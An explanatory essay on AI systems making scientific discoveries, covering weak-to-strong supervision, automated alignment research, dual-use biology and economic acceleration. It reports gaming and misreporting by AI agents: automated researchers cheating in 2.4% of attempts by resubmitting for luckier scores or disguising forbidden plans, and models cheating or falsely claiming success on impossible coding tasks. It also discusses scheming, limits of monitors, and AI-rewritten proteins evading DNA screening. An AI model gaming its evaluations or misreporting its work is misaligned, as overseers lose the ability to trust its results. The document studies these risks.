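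For example, the small model might score 60%, the large model trained on its labels 75%, and the large model trained on correct answers 90%. Training on the small model's labels then recovers half of the gap, (75 − 60) / (90 − 60). The large model can outperform the small one because it has already learned a lot about the subject, so the labels mainly have to show which task people want it to do.

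If training goes on too long, though, the student also learns the teacher's errors. *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (2025) shows mathematically that if the strong model has unlimited data and no limit on how closely it fits the weak model's labels, its performance converges to the weak model's. Stopping earlier and using a better teacher both help. Systematic human errors may be especially hard to overcome, because a capable model can learn a consistent mistake as easily as the truth.

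Agents themselves have since started to improve weak-to-strong training. In a 2026 experiment by Wen and colleagues, agents working on it in parallel reportedly did better than people in a limited comparison (listed in Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*).

### Chess concepts that AlphaZero taught to grandmasters

People could supervise a machine better if they could learn the concepts it uses. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried this with chess, where machines have been stronger than people for decades. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself rather than from human games.

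The team treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal values. To find one, they compared a line of play that AlphaZero chose with inferior lines it had considered. They looked for a vector v, mostly zeros, such that v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at each step, where z⁺ is the internal values along the chosen line and z⁻ is those along an inferior one. Such a vector represents something that the better line has more of. For lines that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.

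Many of these vectors could be useless or already familiar to people, so the team kept a concept only if examples of it helped another AI system learn to play such positions and it contained information missing from human games. In one example, White has a strong attack against the black king. AlphaZero pulls its queen back and moves its pieces to the other side of the board, whereas most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero's plan relieves the pressure on Black, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

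Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles based on the concepts without help, studied AlphaZero's moves, and solved more puzzles. All four improved, by 6 to 42 percentage points, according to the 2023 preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*.

Each player saw only 36 to 48 puzzles. If the team divided them equally among the three phases, the smallest gain could be one more correct answer out of 16, and the largest five more out of 12. All four players received the teaching, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The score measured how often they found AlphaZero's moves, not whether they won more games. Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary and small.

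Even so, the study provides some evidence that people can learn an idea from a machine's internal values before anyone has a name for it. But the participants were some of the best students in the world, and they were studying a game where experts can test an idea within minutes. A supervisor would also have to notice when the machine is wrong, which the grandmasters weren't asked to do.

### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

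Some researchers want agents to help with the supervision problem by doing alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this at Anthropic on ten failures that existing benchmarks can measure, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

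After other agents had surveyed the literature, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel. An agent proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. If an automated monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the model, and the agents shared their results on a forum and a leaderboard. The agents repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

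A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. For example, raising a result from 0.6 to 0.7, when 1 is perfect, scores 0.25. The agents tried to increase the geometric mean of these scores, which is zero if any score is zero, so a large gain on one benchmark couldn't make up for no gain on another. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

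The agents reduced all ten failures. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. They also mostly carried over to open-ended conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. When agents had only one benchmark to improve, the gains did not generalise.

For seven of the failures, Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The paper acknowledges that the comparison favored the agents. The researchers had up to eight hours to write an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. A fairer conclusion is that agents can try many more ideas for the same money. They cost about $4 an hour in model use,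 while the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, that early version scored 65% on the team's alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released version. This is a striking result for around 2,400 training examples. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only the same ten failures.

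A monitor that read the agents' work afterwards found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, which one described as "just a lottery". Others copied a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the methods reported in the paper came from a flagged attempt. The true rate could be higher, because the monitoring relied on Opus 4.8, the same model that did the research, and it may miss tricks that it would judge harmless. Chen and colleagues also warn that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

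### Two research questions graded by the original authors

Chen and colleagues had benchmark scores to improve, and AlphaEvolve had scores from its evaluator. Much research has no such score. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on this kind of research by giving them the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and asking researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. The agents couldn't find the answers online, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

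An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 researched two questions. The first was how to control the "personas" that language models adopt, and the second was how to detect when new data differ from the data that a model for tabular data is suited to. The agent had six days for each, with $3,000 for model use and extra money for computing. The graders gave its papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

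The agents did nearly all of the engineering without help, including repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. This surprised the researchers' collaborators, most of whom had predicted that the agents would get stuck. Their weaknesses were in judgement. On the personas question, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. On the other question, the agent tried a few ways to detect changed data and, when these failed, concluded that no such method could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

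The agents also had AI reviewers, which pointed out many of the same faults. In about fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims in response. Neither started again with a better idea, although both had more than half of their model budget left at the end. The reviewer's verdicts look sensible, but since both papers were bad, nobody can tell whether it would have recognised a good one.

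Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and found similar problems. The agent used up its budget in just over two days. It spent most of the budget on early ideas, which left little for a proper experiment.

Two questions are a very small sample. The graders also knew that a machine had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Some of the team's leaders disclose that they are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves without limit. Bias is unlikely to explain such low scores, given the detailed reviews and released materials, but stronger models might do better.

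The two studies are fairly consistent. Agents did well when people had chosen good measurements in advance, but did badly when the agents themselves had to decide what would count as an answer. The test by Kirgis and colleagues also shows how much work good supervision can take. Their graders could confidently recognise weak work because they had already answered the question themselves, and nobody will have done that when an AI system makes a real discovery.

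### The case for delegating alignment research, and the case against

Bowkis and colleagues outline the plan of those who want to delegate more of this research to AI. People first build agents that can do experimental safety work, then confirm that these agents aren't scheming, meaning that they aren't pursuing a hidden goal. These agents help to show that the next generation is safe, and that generation does the same for its successor. People hand over more of the work at each step. If the steps are small enough, each generation should be able to understand the next, even when people no longer can.

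The main reason to delegate research to AI agents is that skilled researchers are scarce and agents are cheap. If AI systems speed up the development of more capable systems, safety research done at human speed may fall behind. Human researchers make mistakes too, so refusing to delegate would not guarantee better answers. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

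Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, including Irving, argue that the plan could fail even if no agent is scheming. They worry that agents trained on flawed human judgements would produce convincing research with errors that nobody notices. They expect these errors to be harder to find than human ones, because training on people's approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers catch. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to a model that it is being tested. Reviewers would have much more to read, and they might be unable to understand some of the arguments.

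Combining the results is a separate problem. Suppose the odds that a new model is scheming are even, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds of scheming fall to 1 to 2¹⁰, a probability of about 0.1%. If all ten depend on the same assumption, they may provide little more evidence than one paper, which leaves the probability at about one in three. The A-Lab's checks failed because they shared an assumption. Agents that share training data and internal values are especially likely to share assumptions.

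Errors could also accumulate over generations. If the safety assessment of each generation had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake in ten generations would be about 40%.

Science usually recovers from its mistakes. Many 19th-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", until experiments and a better theory persuaded them otherwise. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment research can rely on this, because people might discover the mistake only after releasing a dangerous system. The disagreement depends mainly on whether dangerous behaviour shows up first in weaker models, where it does little harm. If it does, people can learn from it and delegation looks much safer. Otherwise, the first assessment of a model that can do serious damage has to be right.

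Debate and weak-to-strong generalisation don't yet solve the problem. Splitting a safety assessment into smaller questions still leaves some that need judgement, and current forms of debate have no good way to combine answers that share assumptions. Researchers also can't measure whether good behaviour generalises to a task they can't grade.

Some evidence already shows AI systems producing misleading work. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. These failures were easy to catch because the testers knew the tasks were impossible. The rejected papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues were also visibly poor. The argument against delegation is still partly a prediction, because it is about later systems whose mistakes will look more like good research.

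Researchers can already test parts of this kind of supervision. Bowkis and colleagues propose asking an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, then seeing whether people with AI help can find them. Another proposal is to give non-experts questions that experts can answer reliably, then measure how much an oversight method improves the non-experts' judgement.

### What outsiders can check

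Such tests are most useful on the strongest models, which outsiders often can't use. Kirgis and colleagues wanted to test Anthropic's strongest model but couldn't, because the company had limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research. Limits like these may prevent misuse, but they also mean that independent evidence about machine research comes from weaker systems. None of the models tested in July was the one behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and October release.

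Outsiders can check a discovery by an unreleased model if it comes with a Lean proof. But they can't repeat the search that found it, count the failed attempts or see how much people helped, and they would need that information to judge what the model can do. Chen and colleagues' work is more open, since they released their code and benchmarks. Most of their experiments trained models that anyone can download, but nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the one on the early version of Opus 4.8.

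In 2026, AI companies committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company, which could narrow this gap. To judge a discovery, the evaluators would need access to the unreleased model, the prompts and the unsuccessful runs. They would also need permission to publish their findings, or everyone else would still have to rely on the company's word.

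## Discoveries that could be used to cause harm

A discovery can pass every check and still be dangerous, because other people may use it in ways its discoverers did not intend. Researchers call such work dual-use. The clearest examples among discoveries by AI systems are in biology and chemistry, where the methods for designing helpful and harmful molecules overlap.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

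In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, so if the urn contains a black ball and people keep drawing, they will eventually draw it.

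Bostrom's main example is an imaginary history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with household materials. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom considers this difficulty a matter of luck.

Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, the world can't reliably solve its common problems, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output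 that lasts over a decade. He says he doesn't know whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

A technology's danger depends on how easy it is to use and how much damage each use does. If five semi-skilled people could build a small nuclear bomb in a year, most cities would probably survive, but a single group could kill billions if the same effort were enough to release a sufficiently deadly disease.

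Bostrom also describes disasters that don't need a malicious individual. A new weapon might give an advantage to whichever state attacks first, or billions of people might use a profitable technology that does a little damage with each use. Inventors can also miscalculate. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute.

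### Objections to the hypothesis

*On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. Bostrom argues that a few may be enough. One person in a million would be about 8,000 people worldwide, and reducing their number would help surprisingly little. Suppose a new technology could devastate civilisation if enough people misused it, and the number needed could be anywhere from one to a million, with each power of ten equally likely. Halving the number of willing people would then prevent disaster only about 5% of the time, because a factor of two covers about a twentieth of that range on a logarithmic scale.

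In a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson asks for evidence that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs or computer hacking. Many people in technology claim this, but he had yet to see data that show it. He quotes Anders Sandberg, who had found no strong trend either. This counts against the claim that the world has already become more vulnerable. It is weaker evidence against the hypothesis, because one discovery would be enough to make the hypothesis true, and past data might give no warning of that discovery.

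In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Milan Ćirković objects to the urn metaphor because it treats invention as random. New technologies build on older ones, so he thinks people could map which lines of research lead somewhere dangerous and then avoid them. But the map would also show people who want to cause harm where to look.

Bostrom's proposed remedies, much stronger policing and global governance, have drawn the fiercest objections. He imagines everyone wearing a camera and microphone monitored by AI, and calculates that this would cost less than 1% of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person a year. He acknowledges that such measures could have serious downsides but says almost nothing about them. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, fear that a global security elite would pursue its own interests in the name of humanity. Ćirković adds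 that oppression may create the people it is supposed to stop, although his main example is a character from a novel. These are good reasons to reject the remedies, but they don't show that the hypothesis is false.

### Toxic molecules, phage genomes and disguised proteins

In 2022 researchers tested how easily someone could misuse a drug-design model. Such models normally avoid molecules they predict to be toxic, but the researchers made theirs search for toxic ones. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of cancer drug design, the model proposed tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. They included known chemical weapons and new molecules that the model predicted to be even more toxic.

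The researchers published this as a warning and withheld the operational details. The exercise showed that the model was easy to redirect, but they made none of the molecules, so they did not test whether the new ones were as toxic as predicted. Making a designed molecule can also be much harder than designing it, as the MIT team found with its gonorrhoea candidates.

Biologists have gone further and made what their models designed. In 2025 Brian Hie, of Stanford University and the Arc Institute, and his colleagues used two models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to write complete genomes for phages, viruses that infect only bacteria. The models had learned from billions of DNA letters, much as a chatbot learns from text, according to Science News' *AI generated its first working genome*. The team guided the models with the genome of ΦX174, a well-studied phage that infects *E. coli*.

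The models generated thousands of candidate genomes, and the team selected nearly 300. Of the 285 it managed to build, 16 (about 6%) produced working phages, according to Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026). Some of these beat ΦX174 in direct competition, and a mixture of them killed bacteria that had become resistant to it. These phages could be useful in medicine because doctors need alternatives to antibiotics. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, Simon Clarke of the University of Reading called the work very important and its data excellent.

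The vaccine alliance Gavi points out in *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* that the study does not show that AI can design a pandemic virus. The models had a thoroughly studied phage to imitate, and most of the selected designs failed. Specialists worry about how quickly this could change. Scientific American reports that they don't know whether a model could work out the genome of a dangerous virus without training on its close relatives. If it could, leaving those viruses out of the training data would offer little protection.

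Most people who want to make a designed protein or virus have to order its DNA from a supplier. Many suppliers compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether freely available AI tools could defeat this check. The tools can change a protein's sequence enough that screening may miss it, while the protein may still work the same way.

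Screening software failed to detect thousands of rewritten versions of dangerous proteins. Researchers then developed and deployed patches that greatly improved detection of the versions most likely to still work. Software that recognises relatives of known dangerous proteins may still miss a harmful protein that resembles none of them. One scientist told the Science Media Centre that predicting such proteins would be a significant challenge.

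### The laboratory trial with novices

Misusing biology also takes practical skill. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models can make up for a lack of that skill. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

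The participants had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to complete tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus used in gene therapy, and nobody taught them the methods. Staff judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

Only 4 of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The models did help with some of the work. More of the people with models succeeded in growing human cells (68.8%, compared with 55.3% of the others), though chance could explain that difference (P = 0.059). The group with models also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. But the models often gave wrong answers about DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

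So few people finished the core tasks that the trial can't rule out a large effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubled it. The team had expected 18.8% of the internet group to succeed. At the lower rate they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

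The trial is even weaker evidence about later models. The participants used models from mid-2025, more than a year older than the ones that produced the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs. Proving theorems is a different skill from guiding someone through laboratory work, so the improvement in mathematics doesn't show how much the trial's result would change with newer models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

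We can't infer much about experts from the novices' results either. A trained biologist already has the manual skills that the novices lacked and is more likely to notice when a model is wrong, so a model could help an expert more than a novice. But an expert also needs less help, and only a trial with experts could settle the question. The participants also didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which would make a real attempt harder.

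Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety rules set one threshold for models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, and a higher one for models that could help experts create new threats. In 2025 both companies added the safeguards for the lower threshold to some new models because they couldn't rule out that the models had crossed it. The companies make these judgements themselves. Government institutes and outside specialists have tested some models before release, but only with the access the companies gave them. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could make such checks more independent.

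### Why the Riemann proof does not break encryption

Many people believe that proving the Riemann hypothesis would break the encryption that protects bank transactions and private messages. RSA, a widely used encryption system, relies on a public number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone can use the public number to encrypt a message, but decrypting it requires the primes, so someone who could factor the number could read the messages.

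The Riemann hypothesis limits the error in estimates of how many primes there are, such as the estimate that about 10²⁹⁷ primes have 300 digits. It doesn't identify the two primes that divide a particular 600-digit number. Even for a number as small as 8,051, you can know that there are exactly 24 primes up to 89 without knowing that 83 is a factor.

A more general reason not to worry is that programmers don't need a proof to run a program. If the hypothesis led to a fast factoring method, somebody could have written the program decades ago by assuming the hypothesis was true, then checked the factors by multiplying them. Miller's test for prime numbers already relied on the generalised hypothesis in this way, and the proof doesn't make it faster. Some new idea in the proof might conceivably help with factoring, but nobody has announced one.

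To break RSA, someone needs a fast factoring method but doesn't need to prove that it always works. Peter Shor found one for quantum computers in 1994, but today's machines are far too small to use it on real keys. Better algorithms could reduce the size required. In 2019 researchers estimated that breaking a typical RSA key would take 20 million qubits, and by 2025 Craig Gidney of Google had reduced the estimate to less than a million. An AI system that searches for more efficient quantum programs could therefore make a dangerous discovery without proving any famous theorem.

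The P versus NP problem is whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. A proof that the answer is yes could threaten most encryption if it came with a practical algorithm. Most experts expect the answer to be no, and a proof of that would not break any encryption.

### Secrecy, controlled access, screening and defence

In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers, before anyone had a machine that could break RSA. Bostrom calls this approach differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. The order in which technologies arrive matters even if all of them are eventually invented. But users have to adopt the defence in time, because an eavesdropper can record messages today and decrypt them once a large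 enough quantum computer exists. Some threats may also have no good defence.

Keeping a dangerous discovery secret can at best delay its spread, because others can make it independently. Bostrom also describes a dilemma for the discoverer. Colleagues won't stop working on a subject unless they know why they should, but explaining why spreads the dangerous idea. Even a hint can lead others to start looking, as a rumour prompted OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes. A company may therefore have to hide the fact that it has made a discovery, as well as the discovery itself.

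Researchers can publish part of their work and restrict access to the rest. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science holds sensitive data and code from the DNA-screening study and shares them only with approved applicants. This lets other specialists check and extend the work, though someone has to decide which applicants to trust.

Developers can control access to AI models in a similar way. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* lists several options, including usage logs, models that refuse dangerous requests and limits on training data. These measures work best while the developer runs the model on its own computers. The Arc Institute released Evo 2 openly, which lets any laboratory use it to develop treatments but makes misuse much harder to control. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* argues for weighing risks and benefits early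 in development, which makes sense because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

DNA screening applies regardless of which AI model a customer used, or whether they used one at all. It also affects few legitimate researchers, since most orders contain nothing suspicious. Its main weakness is that a customer can look for a supplier that doesn't screen. In a commentary on the phage study, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University called for the law to require screening instead of leaving it to suppliers. According to CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards*, they warned that people can now compose viral genomes with AI but don't yet have the governance to do it safely. A legal requirement would close the most obvious gap, but it would also need to cover machines that let laboratories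 make their own DNA.

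## Whether machine discovery speeds up technological change

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has no immediate practical use, while Google immediately applied AlphaEvolve's small savings in its data centres. Counting discoveries is therefore a poor way to tell how fast technology is changing. A more useful measure is whether the discoveries help people find and apply further ideas more quickly. Economists had a formula for this long before machines made discoveries.

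### How researchers produce ideas

The formula, which Charles Jones proposed in 1995, is

Ȧ = θ S^λ A^φ

Here A is the level of technology, or the stock of useful ideas, and Ȧ is how much researchers add to it per year. S is the number of researchers and θ is a constant. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, for example, four times as many researchers find ideas only twice as fast.

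The exponent φ describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. If φ is 0, they have no effect, and a fixed number of researchers adds the same amount to technology every year. Technology might rise from 100 to 102, 104 and then 106, so its growth rate falls. If φ is 1, the yearly addition is proportional to the existing level of technology, which therefore grows at a constant rate, such as 2% a year. If φ is above 1, growth keeps speeding up even with a fixed number of researchers. If φ is negative, each advance makes the next one harder.

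In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured research productivity across industries by dividing the growth rate in each field by the number of researchers working on it. They found that it was falling almost everywhere. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years took about 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. For the US economy as a whole, research productivity halved about every 13 years, so research effort had to double just as often to keep growth steady. If λ is 1, their figures imply that φ is roughly −2.

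AI systems could act as extra researchers. If they did the work of nine more for every human one, S would become ten times as large. Technology would grow much faster at first, but ideas would then become harder to find and growth would fall back to its old rate. With φ = −2, technology would end up about 2.2 times (10^(1/3)) as advanced as it would otherwise have been, a gain equal to nearly 40 years of growth at 2% a year. Growth would be permanently faster only if the number of AI researchers kept growing faster than the number of human researchers used to.

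### What happens when only part of the work gets faster

The formula treats research as a single activity, but AI may speed up only some parts of a project. Suppose 80% of the work becomes ten times faster and the rest stays the same. A project that took 100 days now takes 8 + 20 = 28 days, which is 3.6 times faster. Even if that 80% took no time, the other 20 days would remain, so the project would be only five times faster. Keeping the tenfold speedup and also doubling the speed of the slow part would help more, because the project would then take 8 + 10 = 18 days, which is 5.6 times faster than the original.

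The limit can be much tighter than that. The lung drug rentosertib took roughly six years to reach its first published results in patients, and designing it took about 18 months of that, so designing it instantly would have saved only about a quarter of the time.

This arithmetic assumes that people will keep doing the same tasks in the same proportions, but they may not. If designing molecules becomes almost free, a company can design thousands and test only the best. If that doubled the share of trials that succeed, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs, although no single drug would arrive sooner. But having more candidates to check can also make a bottleneck worse, as it has for the volunteers who check claimed solutions to Erdős problems.

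### A century in a decade, or decades of adoption

Dario Amodei of Anthropic is one of the best-known advocates of the view that AI will greatly speed up science. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He gave his reasons in a 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he guessed that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He accepted that growing cells and animals and running trials take time. But he thought that much of biology's progress comes from a few broadly useful tools, such as CRISPR. He expected more talent to produce more such tools, because small groups of talented people often invent them and could have done so earlier.

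William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make a more general argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They estimate that the total thinking done by AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that done by people. Once AI systems can do what researchers do, S in the formula would keep growing at an enormous rate, which could outweigh even a strongly negative φ. They think this could produce a century of technological progress in a few years.

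Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform industry. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came when they rearranged the whole factory around many small motors, which took a generation. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products, and adopting those products. Invention can be very fast without speeding up adoption by people and organisations, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

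Economists who study bottlenecks raise the related objection that adding more of one input helps less and less if the others stay fixed. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that this applies to giving more computing power to AI systems that do research if some parts of the work still need people, perhaps because the systems lack "taste" in choosing problems.

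Both sides agree that some steps are slow, but they disagree mainly about whether those steps will stay slow. Amodei himself doubts that politics can move quickly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. If he is right, that supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of medicine, where regulators must approve each new drug.

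### What people have measured so far

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. The bottleneck calculation would give about the same result if writing code were a little over a third of the work of releasing software. The extra code may also have been less useful than the old, in which case the 180% figure overstates the gain.

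In science, AI seems to help individuals more than fields. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined about 41 million papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but research that used AI covered a nearly 5% narrower range of topics. One likely reason is that AI works best where data are plentiful, which draws scientists towards established questions. The comparison can't show that AI caused the extra papers, because productive scientists may have adopted it sooner. Most of the papers examined were also written before AI agents existed. Still, it isn't clear that a field producing more papers on fewer topics is advancing faster.

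AI has hardly changed the wider economy yet. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

People who work with AI report far larger gains. Technical workers in one 2026 survey said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's staff said about four times. Such estimates deserve little trust, because experienced programmers in a 2025 trial believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

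### Whether AI can speed up its own development

AI research has fewer outside bottlenecks than medicine or manufacturing, because a company can run most of its experiments on its own computers. A better model can help its developers find better training methods, which produce an even better model. People call this recursive self-improvement, although the term covers everything from programmers using a coding assistant to an AI system that builds its successor alone.

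The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine that could design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues disagree because, even with no people involved, progress would slow if new ideas became harder to find faster than the machines became better at finding them. They therefore ask under what conditions AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and computing. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration.

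Whether it happens depends on three quantities, whose product must be greater than 1:

| Quantity | Rough estimate |
|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency for a given growth in research effort | 1, since both have roughly tripled each year |
| Growth in research effort when AI capability rises by one point | Unknown |
| Points of capability gained when algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of 2.7 | 6.5 |

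Algorithmic efficiency is higher when a developer needs less computing to train a model to a given level. Capability is measured in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Each point would have to add about 15% to research effort, since 1 × 0.15 × 6.5 is about 1.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. If Anthropic's engineers really became four times as productive over those 16 points, each point added about 9% to their productivity (1.09^16 ≈ 4). They would have had to become roughly ten times as productive to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining, though they think it is getting stronger.

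This conclusion is fragile because it relies on a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. The paper also lists a 2026 estimate of a tenfold increase, which would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. However, research effort has probably also grown faster lately, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used for running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Companies could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how they divide their research spending.

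AI research also has bottlenecks. In 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments and other work rather than final training runs. A thousand agents with good ideas would soon have to wait for the same chips to test them. Some improvements are also limited. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, rewriting it can at most double its speed. AI may therefore cause a spurt of progress that ends when the easy improvements run out.

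How quickly AI self-improvement speeds up research depends on delays as well as on how much each model helps build the next. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the delay between an improvement in an AI system and the resulting gain in research productivity. If a company takes a year to train, test and deploy each model, its research accelerates less per year than that of a company that takes a month, even if each model helps equally with the next.

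### METR's investigation of Anthropic

In November 2026, better evidence arrived about one company. METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, report how much the figure depends on the method:

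| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 to 3) |
| Anthropic's own capabilities index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| Different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from other companies | 1.4 times |

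METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If that is right, Anthropic without AI's help would have been progressing only about 1.2 times as fast as before.

In informal polls, Anthropic employees gave a much higher figure for their own work. They said the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered these polls very weak evidence. Even if the answers were accurate, the smaller figure for the company could also be right. If half of the work became 12 times faster and the other half didn't change, the whole would be only about 1.8 times faster.

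The benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers, so they may exaggerate how much more useful the models became. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in this conclusion. Its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

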